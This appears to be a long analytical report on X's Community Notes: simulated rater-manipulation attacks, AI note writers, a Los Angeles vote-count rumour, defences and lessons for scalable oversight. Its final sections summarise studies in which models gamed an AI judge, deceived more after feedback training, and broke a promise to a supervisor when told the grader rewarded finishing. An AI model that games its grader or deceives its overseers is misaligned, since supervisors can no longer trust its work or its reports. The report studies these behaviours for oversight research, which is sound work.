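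Bridging is meant to discount accounts that always take the same side, but five such accounts can still lower a note's score substantially if that side has few other raters. In the simplified setting used earlier, a note's score is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates. Suppose 80% of left-leaning raters and 30 of 40 right-leaning raters approve a note, giving it a score of about 0.78. Five more right-leaning accounts that reject the note would lower its score to 0.73. If only four right-leaning people had rated the note and three had approved it, the same five accounts would lower its score from 0.78 to 0.57.

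Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* to find out how many hostile raters the algorithm can tolerate. They ran X's open-source algorithm on ratings of 20,000 artificial notes by 10,750 artificial raters. Because they had generated the notes themselves, they knew which ones were helpful. Some raters voted against helpful notes that leaned one way and rated all other notes honestly.

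The algorithm began to hide more of the targeted notes when hostile raters reached about 5% of the total. At about 20%, it hid all the targeted notes, while notes leaning the other way did no worse than before. The attack needed fewer people when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate mainly by political side. Hostile raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of the total to hide nine in ten targeted notes, depending on the combination of these two conditions.

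X's filter for unreliable raters worked well while hostile raters were rare. But in simulations where hostile raters opposed every helpful note, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters. By then they had changed the provisional verdicts used to measure every rater's reliability.

Indicator cites these percentages in support of its own findings, but the two aren't directly comparable. At 5% of the 605,000 people active in the programme each month, a group would need about 30,000 accounts to suppress one side's notes across X. The British network only had to succeed on 84 tweets, and five accounts voting on a note with 30 other ratings make up 14% of its raters.

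Truong and colleagues also report high error rates without hostile raters. Between about a third and four-fifths of helpful notes were not shown, and when notes were strongly polarised, nearly 80% of those shown fell short of the standard. Many of these errors probably involved notes close to the standard, since in the baseline condition, shown notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been shown. With 25% hostile raters, the targeted notes that were still shown were 55% less helpful. The figures depend on assumptions about how honest raters score notes. The simulations examined only X's core formula and filter, and X has other checks.

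### Dependence on very active raters

Raters can have an outsized influence without coordinating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters gave about four-fifths of the ratings. The most active tenth were the most politically divided and leaned towards protecting posts by Republicans.

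The researchers then reran X's algorithm without the busiest raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of the 152,565 shown notes (3%) lost that status. Removing 10,000 people, under 1% of all raters, changed the verdicts much more, especially for rejected notes. The sets of rejected notes before and after overlapped by only 69%.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that a small, polarised group holds substantial power over what readers see, but their experiment is better evidence that notes depend on this group's ratings. Very active raters supply many of the ratings that notes need to reach a verdict, so some notes would lose their status without those ratings even if these raters voted like everyone else. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the change comes from who these raters are. A note that loses its status without ten people's ratings also needed many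 others to agree with them.

### Faked agreement and cheaper accounts

Getting a poor note shown is harder than getting a good one hidden, because it takes approval from accounts that seem to disagree with each other. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group could fake such agreement using accounts whose past ratings put them on different sides. The tests were simulations on X's published data, and four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

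In tests, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores past the cut-off, but none of the notes that scored low enough for rejection. So faked agreement is mainly a danger with mediocre notes, and much less with notes that raters have clearly rejected. The tests covered only the core formula and did not account for the extra ratings that a note attracts once X shows it, which can lead X to take it down again.

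Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulation costs about $30 per note, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers. Language models can't supply phone numbers, so they would lower this cost only slightly. They can read notes and vote in a consistent character, but that work was already cheap, at an estimated five cents a rating.

Models probably help more with disguising coordinated accounts. X looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often, so a group that wants to avoid detection must give each account a varied and believable history. This is tedious for people, but software can do it continuously. A careless attempt would still be easy to spot. In Costabile and colleagues' offline experiment, the simulated Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other far more than real people do.

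Neither the British network nor the Telegram campaign is evidence of automated rating. Indicator mentions no use of AI, and the Telegram channel recruited people. Ratings could be automated even though there is no official interface for submitting them, since CJR found an automated note writer working outside the official channels. Automated ratings would be harder to notice than automated notes, because a rating has no text to examine.

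AI writing may also have made it easier to hide notes. Because the Community Writer can withdraw a note after only three or four ratings, a few hostile raters might get an accurate note withdrawn without having to outweigh other raters. The withdrawal model accounts for which side the negative ratings come from, which should help it discount partisan opposition, but X would need to test this with deliberately hostile ratings.

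### Notes written to win approval

CJR documented false AI notes about the Boston protest video and Donald Trump's presidency. Raters approved none of these notes, which are cruder than the persuasive but wrong ones that Li and colleagues predicted. They look like ordinary mistakes, and the account behind the Boston note later posted a correction with a screenshot of its error.

These cases are weak evidence of how often persuasive false notes succeed. An error in an unapproved note is relatively easy to find because raters have already objected to it. Once both sides have approved a note, few people have a reason to check it again. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told CJR that there had definitely been inaccurate Community Notes before, so approval doesn't guarantee accuracy.

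Offline evidence suggests the risk is real. Readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment trusted GPT-4's badly sourced corrections almost as much as well-researched ones, even though nobody had trained that model to win approval from both sides. The Community Writer's main drafting model has been trained to do so, though it is also better equipped to check its sources.

A dishonest operator could also submit false notes through the official interface. X's quota system would penalise the attempts that raters catch. Suppose an AI writer submits 500 notes a day with a hit rate of 20%, then replaces ten of them with false notes, all of which raters reject. If the other 490 do as well as before, the hit rate falls to 17.6% and the daily quota to 356. But if raters approve the ten false notes, the writer's record improves. The quota is therefore a reasonable defence against clumsy deception, but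 it offers no protection against the kind that Li and colleagues worry about.

Notes can also mislead by omission. A note might correctly say that a politician voted against a bill but leave out that the politician had voted for a nearly identical one. Bridging offers some protection, since the politician's supporters are likely to know about the other vote and object. It offers less when the missing fact is obscure, because raters can only object to omissions they know about.

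### Slant through the choice of posts

Bridging scores each note separately and never compares the posts that received notes with those that didn't. Suppose each party's supporters publish 100 equally misleading posts. An AI writer drafts accurate notes on 60 posts from one party and 20 from the other, and X shows half of the notes in each group. Readers then see 30 corrections of one side and 10 of the other, even though each note may be fair and raters on both sides may have found it helpful.

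Unequal coverage does not by itself prove that a writer is biased, because fair coverage will also be unequal if one side posts more false claims. Nudo and colleagues cite research that found that note writers flagged Republican posts as misleading significantly more often than Democratic ones. Neither biased raters nor the make-up of X's users could fully explain the difference.

Indicator observed that the subjects and languages AI writers cover depend on how their operators set them up. The Community Writer's feeds depend on users' requests, and people may be more eager to request notes on their opponents' posts. Giving more weight to people whose earlier requests led to helpful notes should limit frivolous requests, but it doesn't correct for someone who makes good requests about only one party.

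The model that selects among those posts could reinforce an initial slant, because Miller and colleagues designed it to use an account's history of notes. That history is useful if the same accounts keep posting false claims. But if an account has received few notes because writers used to overlook it, the model may continue to select few of its posts.

Raters narrow the coverage further by concentrating on posts from a limited set of authors. Nudo and colleagues estimate that the number of different authors each rater covers levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if people chose posts at random. Notes on familiar political opponents may therefore collect ratings faster than equally good notes on less familiar accounts.

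Researchers could measure slant by taking a random sample of widely seen posts, hiding the authors' names and having a politically mixed panel judge how misleading each post is. They could then compare how often equally misleading posts from each side received a proposed note, and how often X displayed one. The rates of proposed notes would show whether the writers were selective, while the rates of displayed notes would also reflect the raters' choices.

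### X as owner, scorer and writer

X owns the site, maintains the scoring code, and runs the accounts that write most of the notes shown. The Community Notes team is part of SpaceXAI, which also develops the Grok models behind those accounts. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power over misinformation that the programme was meant to give to users, but acknowledges that a diverse group of raters still has to approve each note.

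X's main reply is that it has no override, since users decide which notes appear. Outsiders can check this by recalculating the results from X's scoring code and its ratings data, which it publishes after a 48-hour delay. This seems feasible, since Selvam and colleagues ran all of their experiments on one large computer. If X forced a prominent note onto the site or removed one by hand, somebody would probably notice. But small discrepancies would be hard to interpret, because Nudo and colleagues could not reproduce some features of the live system, such as the timing of its calculations and any undocumented rules.

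The Straits Times reports that the election falsehoods without a note included some that Elon Musk had promoted. A missing note on one of Musk's posts would be expected even if the platform did not favour him, because NewsGuard found no note on more than nine in ten of the false posts in its study.

X also replies that its AI writer follows the same rules as everyone else's. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, runs separately from X's internal systems, and faces the same entry test and quotas. These safeguards are useful, but outside developers are not allowed to build the same kind of writer. X's team trained its main drafting model on Community Notes data, while X's developer terms forbid outsiders to use its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

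Cost adds to this advantage because, as DiResta points out, an unpaid outsider would struggle to afford as many drafts as X's accounts produce. X's accounts may well deserve their success, but their dominance doesn't prove they write better notes than an outsider could with the same resources.

X has been unusually open about the Community Writer's code. It has released the prompts for the drafting models and the rejectors, as well as the training code for the models that select posts and withdraw notes. Outsiders can learn less from this about the main drafting model, CN Grok, because it depends more on its training than on its short prompt. They can't tell from the prompt what preferences the model acquired in training.

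Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the researcher Simon Willison found that the Grok chatbot checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The article is openly hostile to Musk and concerns the chatbot, not the note writer. Still, the finding is a reason to test whether Musk's views affect the company's other models.

Raters would probably reject a note that openly repeated Musk's opinions, but they would have much more trouble detecting bias in which posts the models skipped. If the Community Writer's drafting models returned no note slightly more often for posts the company liked, raters would have no bad note to reject, and recalculating the scores from public data would not reveal the bias. X could address this concern by publishing a list of the posts its writer considered, with the stage at which it dropped each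 one. Outsiders could also run the released prompts on matched posts that differ only in whom they criticise, although they would need access to the same trained models.

X was also slow to disclose its own role, so earlier assessments of the programme, such as the R Street Institute's, could not consider the company's conflict of interest.

### Defences and how well they work

X already requires raters to have a phone number from a trusted carrier. This makes running many accounts more expensive, but it proves only that somebody has paid for each number. Stricter identity checks would make running many accounts even harder, though Selvam and colleagues warn that such checks would also exclude legitimate contributors.

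X also limits the influence of its busiest raters by recalculating scores without the most active 0.1%, which would be about 1,300 of the people in Nudo and colleagues' data. Notes whose scores fall too low in this calculation need more ratings before X shows them. A separate rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the political divide. This stops crude one-sided campaigns but adds little protection against a group that already controls accounts on both sides.

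A newer defence uses the ratings that X has asked for, through notifications or a feed of notes needing attention. X calculates a second score from these ratings alone and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. Manipulators can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, a manipulator would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost from about $30 to about $3,000. These estimates come from a cost model with an assumed sampling rate, so they don't show how many attacks the defence has stopped. The defence also makes it more important for X to choose fairly whom to ask.

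These score checks and minimums can keep a bad note from appearing, but they can't restore a good one that hostile raters have voted down. Both the British network and the Telegram channel were trying to get notes hidden. X's detection of accounts that vote alike is more relevant to such cases, because X can discard those accounts' ratings. Truong and colleagues suggest that X also watch for a sudden drop in the number of notes it shows with a particular leaning. They caution that the algorithm's own estimates of leaning become unreliable during an attack, so X would need to classify the notes another way.

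Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the formula itself. Today's version gives every rater who passes the filters equal weight in judging a note's quality, once it has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. Their version adds one number per rater:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (quality sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)

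Quality sensitivity measures how much a person's ratings follow the quality scores estimated from everyone's ratings, after accounting for leniency and politics. A person whose sensitivity is near zero has little effect on those scores. Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. The median rater kept about the same influence as before, while the rater at the first percentile had about half as much. Sensitivity seems to be a lasting trait, at least among active raters. For people with at least 500 ratings, estimates from two random halves of their ratings correlated at 0.89.

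To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers had groups of real raters with established records vote against good notes from the other political side. The table converts the results into typical shifts, in standard deviations of note scores.

| Raters in each attacking group | Typical shift, current formula | Typical shift, new formula | Reduction in squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 8% |
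| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 31% |

Goyal and colleagues report squared shifts, which make the improvement look larger. The new formula reduced the movement by between 4% and 22% in ordinary distance. That is useful, but coordinated groups could still push scores down a long way, partly because people with a good record keep their influence when they begin to vote dishonestly. The researchers suggest giving recent behaviour more weight.

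The new formula may be more useful for saving raters' time. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to come equally close to its own later estimate of a note's quality. If this also held for ordinary notes, X could reach verdicts sooner and cope better with the extra notes from AI writers.

But the method has no independent measure of quality, so it gives more influence to raters who agree with the others. Suppose most people on both sides approve a fluent AI note whose source doesn't support it, and a few open the link and object. If this happens often, the formula will score the careful raters as poor judges of quality and reduce their influence. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their test on real ratings could not detect a model that settles quickly on a wrong answer. They also tested the formula on artificial data with known note quality, where it recovered the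 true scores better than the current formula. However, they designed that data so that good raters' votes followed true quality, so the test did not cover cases where most honest raters make the same mistake.

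## Disputed claims on which raters do not agree

Bridging can fail even when nobody manipulates it. If many people on one political side believe a false claim, they may reject every accurate note about it, and X will then show none of them. The best-documented example is a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026.

### A one-minute gap in the vote count

Posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes to the count, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, traced the claim to figures that appeared briefly on news websites, which take their results from an automated Associated Press feed. On the night of 3 June, the feed updated one group of candidates about a minute before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates.

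| Candidate | Votes gained in the update | Total in the screenshot | Total after the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Bass | 12,850 | 130,429 | 130,429 |
| Spencer Pratt | 21,870 | 86,323 | 108,193 |
| Nithya Raman | 9,521 | 71,470 | 71,470 |

The screenshot showed new vote totals for Bass and Raman but an old one for Pratt, who had gained the most votes of the three. But Pratt was slipping from second place to third as the count went on, so the screenshot looked like evidence of fraud, and Elon Musk boosted accounts that said it was.

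Anyone could check the claim against the county's published results. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, did so and called it false. Lead Stories' *Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes* (2026) reproduces his statement.

### Where agreement failed

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined X's public data as of 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes disputed the claim and eight defended it, but X showed none of the 60.

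NoteTracker, a tool from Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked. It classified nearly all of the accurate notes as deadlocked.

Poor drafting is also unlikely to explain why none of the 51 accurate notes was shown. Dozens of people wrote notes, and AI writers contributed 13. If each accurate note had had an independent 8.9% chance of being shown, the usual rate for human notes, the chance of all 51 failing would have been under 1%, so whatever blocked them was something they had in common.

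DiResta concludes that a committed political faction can in effect veto a basic fact check. That is probably right, but the analysis relies on the notes' statuses and doesn't break down the ratings by political side. X publishes the ratings, so researchers could check whether the objections came mainly from right-leaning raters, and whether a few accounts made most of them, as they might in an organised campaign.

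The raters' reasons are also worth checking. Some notes cited the county's results page, and others a project that charts the county's data. A rater who suspects the county of falsifying the count has little reason to accept either. That suspicion is a weaker reason to dismiss Essayli's statement, and DiResta takes the continuing deadlock as a sign that evidence had stopped mattering. This may be too pessimistic, since some notes may predate the statement. Comparing notes that cited Essayli with notes that cited only the county would show whether a source from the raters' own side helps.

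On a post with 2.9 million views, X's collaborative-note tool confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had displayed, but wrongly wrote that Pratt had received no additional votes in one batch. Later versions of the note corrected the error, but raters didn't approve any of the versions.

### An AI writer for election rumours

A few months later, DiResta built an AI writer that responds to note requests about American elections.

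The bot can check election claims about when polling places close or which documents voters need if the official websites that publish this information don't block the bot. Rumours about a particular incident are much harder to check. If a video seems to show an election worker doing something odd with ballots, the bot has to work out where and when it happened, then find an account from somebody who knows. There may not be one in the first hours, because the officials who could explain the video are busy running the election.

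The bot can't reject a story just because it is familiar. DiResta says that the same stories about dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines return at every election, but that rumours are powerful because some turn out to be true. In the Los Angeles case, the Grok chatbot at first called the vote update anomalous, though it added that the data might be incomplete. It rejected the rumour only after corrections had appeared online.

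More capable models won't fix this by themselves, because election officials have the information the models lack. In 2020 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a website called Rumor Control that quickly explained viral allegations. A similar site that allowed automated access would probably help an election bot more than better drafting.

In October 2026 the bot submitted a note about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In *Elon Musk’s James Talarico Smear Blew Up In His Face*, Heer (2026) reports that Musk repeatedly promoted a false story that Talarico had left the campaign trail after a mental breakdown and was receiving counselling at a centre in Ohio. Talarico had the flu. DiResta cites this note and the Los Angeles ones as examples of how hard it is to get people to agree on facts.

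The rumour also spread through many posts. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reports an analysis that found 605 copied or nearly identical posts, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them. If each copy needed its own note and each note needed ten ratings, answering this one rumour would take more than 6,000 ratings.

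### Notes before the November vote

NewsGuard found that 93.1% of false midterm posts on X had no note. The Straits Times reports that 13 posts had one. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard checked about 190 posts. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) notes that the news agency's report didn't explain the calculation. It also says NewsGuard's wider election tracker had found 27 false claims appearing 382 times across 12 platforms. If the posts on X came from the same set, they repeated a fairly small number of claims, and one deadlock like the Los Angeles one could account for many of the missing notes.

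The percentage also doesn't show why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody proposed any, too few people rated them, or raters disagreed. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of The Atlantic, who wrote at least two days before the vote that Community Notes was failing on most election falsehoods, even with AI writers taking part.

Results were also poor in 2024, before AI writers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%) did not display the accurate notes written for them, according to Fortune (2024). In a sample from Election Day that year, Indicator found a visible note on 29% of the posts that could be fact-checked. The samples differ too much to show whether coverage got worse between 2024 and 2026, but they give no sign that AI writers have solved the problem. The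 2024 count of 209 posts is more useful than NewsGuard's for identifying causes, because people had already written accurate notes for those posts and more writers would not have helped.

Raters in Meta's programme, where people write all the notes, agreed on a fair number of political notes. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta published between 4 October and 3 November and classified 1,669 as about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. Many added unneeded context or opinion, so agreement on a political note doesn't always mean that it corrects anything. Meta publishes only the successful notes, so outsiders can't tell how many accurate ones failed.

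### Which false claims get notes

Single cases and election samples can exaggerate the problem, since journalists look for failures. *Patterns in Fact-Checking for Community Notes on Xitter* (Bruns, 2026) describes broader evidence that Morgan Wack presented at a conference in September 2026. Wack's project examined how easy claims were to check and how plausible they were. Claims that were easy to check got notes more often than claims that were hard to check. The hard-to-check claims also tended to be plausible, and only 4.6% of claims that were both hard to check and plausible received a note.

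Wack suggested, as one explanation, that difficult claims take more work but bring the writer no greater reward. AI writers could help, because extra research takes a model little effort. But X's quota gives AI writers a similar reason to prefer easy posts.

The Los Angeles claim doesn't fit Wack's pattern, since it was easy to check. Political division seems to be a separate obstacle. Wack reported that requiring agreement across parties suppresses more than 40% of genuinely helpful notes, though that figure depends on who decides which notes qualify. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the system moderates polarising content too little by design and that this creates risks for elections. ISD calls the problem a "paradox of consensus" because the agreement requirement maintains broad trust but may also keep notes off controversial posts.

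Still, raters can agree on notes on posts by members of either party. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that raters found 10% of notes on posts by Republicans helpful and 7% of those on posts by Democrats, close to the 8.9% for human notes in general. The posts weren't necessarily about politics, however. Agreement is probably hardest to get when a side's supporters care about the claim itself, as many conservatives did about the vote count.

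### Three reasons why a note stays undecided

"Needs More Ratings" is a misleading name for a status that covers at least three different problems.

| Problem | Signs in X's data | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few ratings | Fewer than ten ratings, or almost none from one side | Asking more people to rate, especially on the missing side |
| Missing evidence | Notes arrive late, cite weak sources or contradict each other | Faster statements from officials and reporters, on sites that bots can read |
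| Real disagreement | Many ratings from both sides, with low approval on one | Sources that the doubtful side trusts, if there are any |

A rumour can lack evidence at first and divide raters later. In Los Angeles, evidence was scarce for the first few hours and plentiful within days, but by then raters were deadlocked.

Miller and colleagues found that 46% of undecided notes across X had at least ten ratings, so no more than that share can have failed because raters disagreed about facts. The true share must be lower, because the group also includes mediocre notes and notes on posts that didn't need one. NewsGuard's researchers could separate the causes for election claims by checking, for each false post, whether anyone had proposed an accurate note and how each side had rated it.

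### How far better drafting can help

Some field data seems to contradict the Los Angeles case. In data from the R Street Institute, X showed AI notes about twice as often as human ones. Among centrist raters, politics was one of the subjects where Li and Bakker's AI writer had its largest advantage. If models write political notes that people like better, one might expect those notes to break deadlocks.

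Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 20% of right-leaning raters approve a note. In the simplified setting used earlier, its score is the midpoint, 0.55. A rewrite that wins over every remaining left-leaning rater raises the score only to 0.60. Even with that unanimous support, the note would need 60% approval on the right to reach 0.80, triple its current level. Most of the gain has to come from the side that rejects the facts, and in Li and Bakker's trial the advantage of AI notes disappeared among firmly right-leaning raters.

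It persisted among moderately left-leaning ones. If that holds for disputed claims, AI drafting would do more to correct falsehoods popular on the left than those popular on the right. Nobody seems to have tested this.

So both findings can be true. Many political posts contain an old video or a misattributed quotation, and a clear, well-sourced note can satisfy raters on both sides. AI writers may well get more of those notes shown. They also tend to pick such posts, which raises their average but doesn't show that they can settle a claim like the one about Pratt's votes.

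### Whether X should show notes without agreement

X defends the rule on the grounds that a note has to be credible to the people it corrects. The team tested this idea early on with mock-up notes about subjects such as COVID, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. In the interview with Baxter and colleagues, Coleman recalls that people who liked the author of a post still appreciated a note saying the post might be wrong. This suggests that a specific correction can be credible to a hostile audience. But the team wrote the mock-ups itself, so the test could not show how often real raters would approve real notes.

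The Los Angeles case contains a better argument for the rule, which hid the eight notes defending the false claim as well as the 51 accurate ones. Oremus describes an exodus of liberals from X, and if most of the remaining raters believed the rumour, a majority rule could have placed a note confirming it under a post that millions of people saw. If X had shown every note, the accurate ones would have outnumbered the false ones by about six to one, so anyone who thinks a false note does more than about six times as much harm as an accurate one does good should prefer showing none.

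Most people would probably set that ratio lower for a claim with such a clear public record. Withholding a correction also harms readers who might have accepted it. Many of the 25 million views must have come from people with no firm opinion, even if DiResta is right that no correction can reach those who see agreement among sources as proof of a conspiracy. The undecided readers saw the accusation without the county's figures because raters couldn't agree to show them.

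How much this matters depends on what else a platform does to check claims. DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking but objects to its use as a replacement. X and Meta no longer offer professional fact-checking in the United States. The Straits Times reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has said notes are not an adequate substitute for fact-checkers.

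Wack suggested passing stalled claims to professional fact-checkers, among other remedies. This would have worked quickly for the Los Angeles posts, since PolitiFact had already ruled on the claim. But it would also bring back the outside judges many Republicans distrust, and publishing their verdicts as community notes could damage trust in the notes that raters did agree on.

X could avoid this by keeping the two visibly separate. When raters deadlock over accurate notes on a factual claim about an election, X could show a plain link to the official results, without a verdict or the Community Notes name. If it did this on a random half of such posts, it could measure whether the link slowed reposting and whether people on either side came to trust ordinary notes less.

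## What the evidence teaches about supervising AI on contested claims

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people could not fully check without help. Researchers mostly study it in experiments, with paid participants or with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. Community notes on X are a rare example of it in everyday use. Models draft more notes than volunteers could research, people without special expertise judge them, and X trains its main drafting model on what those people found helpful. In 2025, Li and colleagues suggested borrowing tools from scalable oversight to help raters.

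Community Notes are an easy case for supervising AI, so success with them would be weak evidence about harder tasks. A note is short and links to its sources, so a rater who doubts it can often check it in a few minutes, which nobody could do with a large program or a long research report. A mistaken note also does limited damage, and raters can get it taken down. Failure with notes would be more worrying, though it could simply mean that unpaid volunteers don't check much.

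Mistakes are harder to count in Community Notes than in most oversight experiments, which use questions with known answers. X has no answer key, even for plain questions of fact, and people often disagree about whether a post needs a note at all.

### Raters run out before notes do

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026), the study behind Wack's conference talk, provides good evidence that raters' attention is the scarce resource. The researchers collected 2,250 posts about COVID vaccines that had received a proposed note between January 2024 and June 2025, and asked survey participants how hard each claim would be to check. X showed a note on 9.3% of the posts judged easiest and 5.0% of those judged hardest. Volunteers had proposed about as many notes on the hard posts as on the easy ones, but the leading note received about 25 fewer ratings on the hardest posts than on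 the easiest. "Not helpful" ratings did not increase with difficulty, so raters seem to have skipped those notes rather than objected to them.

Some of the gap in ratings may result from notes failing to be shown, because notes collect more ratings once X shows them. The sample also leaves out posts with no proposed notes, so it can't show how often writers skip hard claims. But if raters do avoid hard claims, AI writers will still have trouble getting notes on those claims shown, even when the notes are well researched. Any kind of oversight has the same difficulty, because the work that most needs human review also takes the most effort to check.

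X saves raters' time by letting models discard most drafts first, which gives those models power over what people judge. An experiment at Google DeepMind can be used to estimate what this arrangement misses. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI fact-checker and human raters judged 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and gave people the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

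People improved the result even though they judged only 15% of the sentences. But the published figures imply that the AI got about 125 of its confident verdicts wrong and people got about 43 of theirs wrong, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person looked at. That system also sorted sentences by a measure that tracked accuracy fairly well, whereas most of the Community Writer's filters predict approval.

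### Mistakes that agreement doesn't catch

Bridging filters out partisan slant better than errors that both sides share. *Beyond the Crowd* gives a rough idea of how common shared errors are. It used GPT-4.1 to check 634 health notes that X's raters had approved. In about 11% of the notes, the cited evidence was not relevant to the post, and in another 14%, it was relevant but the note misrepresented it.

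One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note that linked to an association page about preventing heart disease, but the page didn't mention COVID vaccines. Anyone, whatever their politics, could have seen the problem by opening the link.

Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that misrepresented relevant evidence and sorted the errors by cause, but they did not check the notes that GPT-4.1 had passed, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. A note can also be true even if its source doesn't support it. This may be why the results look so much worse than in the earlier audit, where medical professionals rated nearly all of a set of COVID-19 notes accurate. A weak source still matters for oversight because it suggests that raters approved the note without checking it.

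### When approval becomes the target

A supervisor learns less from approval once a system has been trained to win it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward). They trained a Gemini model to produce solutions that the judge, a weaker Gemini model that did not change during training, would accept. The problems had known answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong.

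The judge accepted more and more solutions as training went on, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the answer key, the researchers would have seen only the rising approval. X is closer to the position of having no answer key. It can see how often raters approve its drafting model's notes, but it has published no measure of how many are true. Its raters may be harder to exploit than one fixed model because they are a large and changing group of people.

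*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training models only on how far they shift beliefs substantially increased misbehaviour, including fabrication. Also rewarding acceptable methods, together with better guidance and a stronger starting model, improved both behaviour and persuasiveness. The equivalent for Community Notes would be to reward a draft partly for describing its sources correctly.

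Other results are less clear. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained small models to win over simulated audiences. In one set of sales tests, misrepresentation rose by 40% or 57%, depending on the training method, but in several other sets the increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is more relevant to breaking news, because note writers often lack the relevant facts in the first hours of a rumour. Before training on human feedback, a model made deceptively positive claims in 20.9% of cases where it lacked the relevant fact, and in 11.8% of cases where it knew the fact was unfavourable. Training increased deception most where the fact was missing.

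*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models learn to please their grader. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

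A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the documents said about the grader had a much larger effect later in training. A model like this can do well on every test while its good behaviour depends on signs that the grader will reward it. Further training may only teach it more about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would be enough to prevent this.

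None of this shows that X's drafting model favors raters' approval over accuracy. X could test for that with the same method by training one copy of the model on documents saying that raters open every link and another on documents saying that they rarely do, then comparing how faithfully the two copies describe their sources.

### Debate as help for raters

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The idea is that a false claim is usually easier for an able opponent to expose than for the other model to defend. Critique needs only one helper, which looks for flaws in work that a model has already produced. Li and colleagues suggest that one model could attack a note, checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, while another defends it. This would give raters an opposing case that they now often lack, because AI writers never submit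 notes defending a post.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, questioned the AI over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

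| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. That is encouraging for bridging, which needs people on both sides to recognise a good note. The abstract gives debate's benefit as 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones because it compares final accuracy after a debate with final accuracy after a single adviser.

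The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against a judge who was already right. Only 49% of those judges kept the correct answer, and among those with mainstream views, only 40% did. The adviser was wrong about half the time by design, so a real assistant should mislead people less often. But the result shows how easily one confident model can talk people out of a correct judgement.

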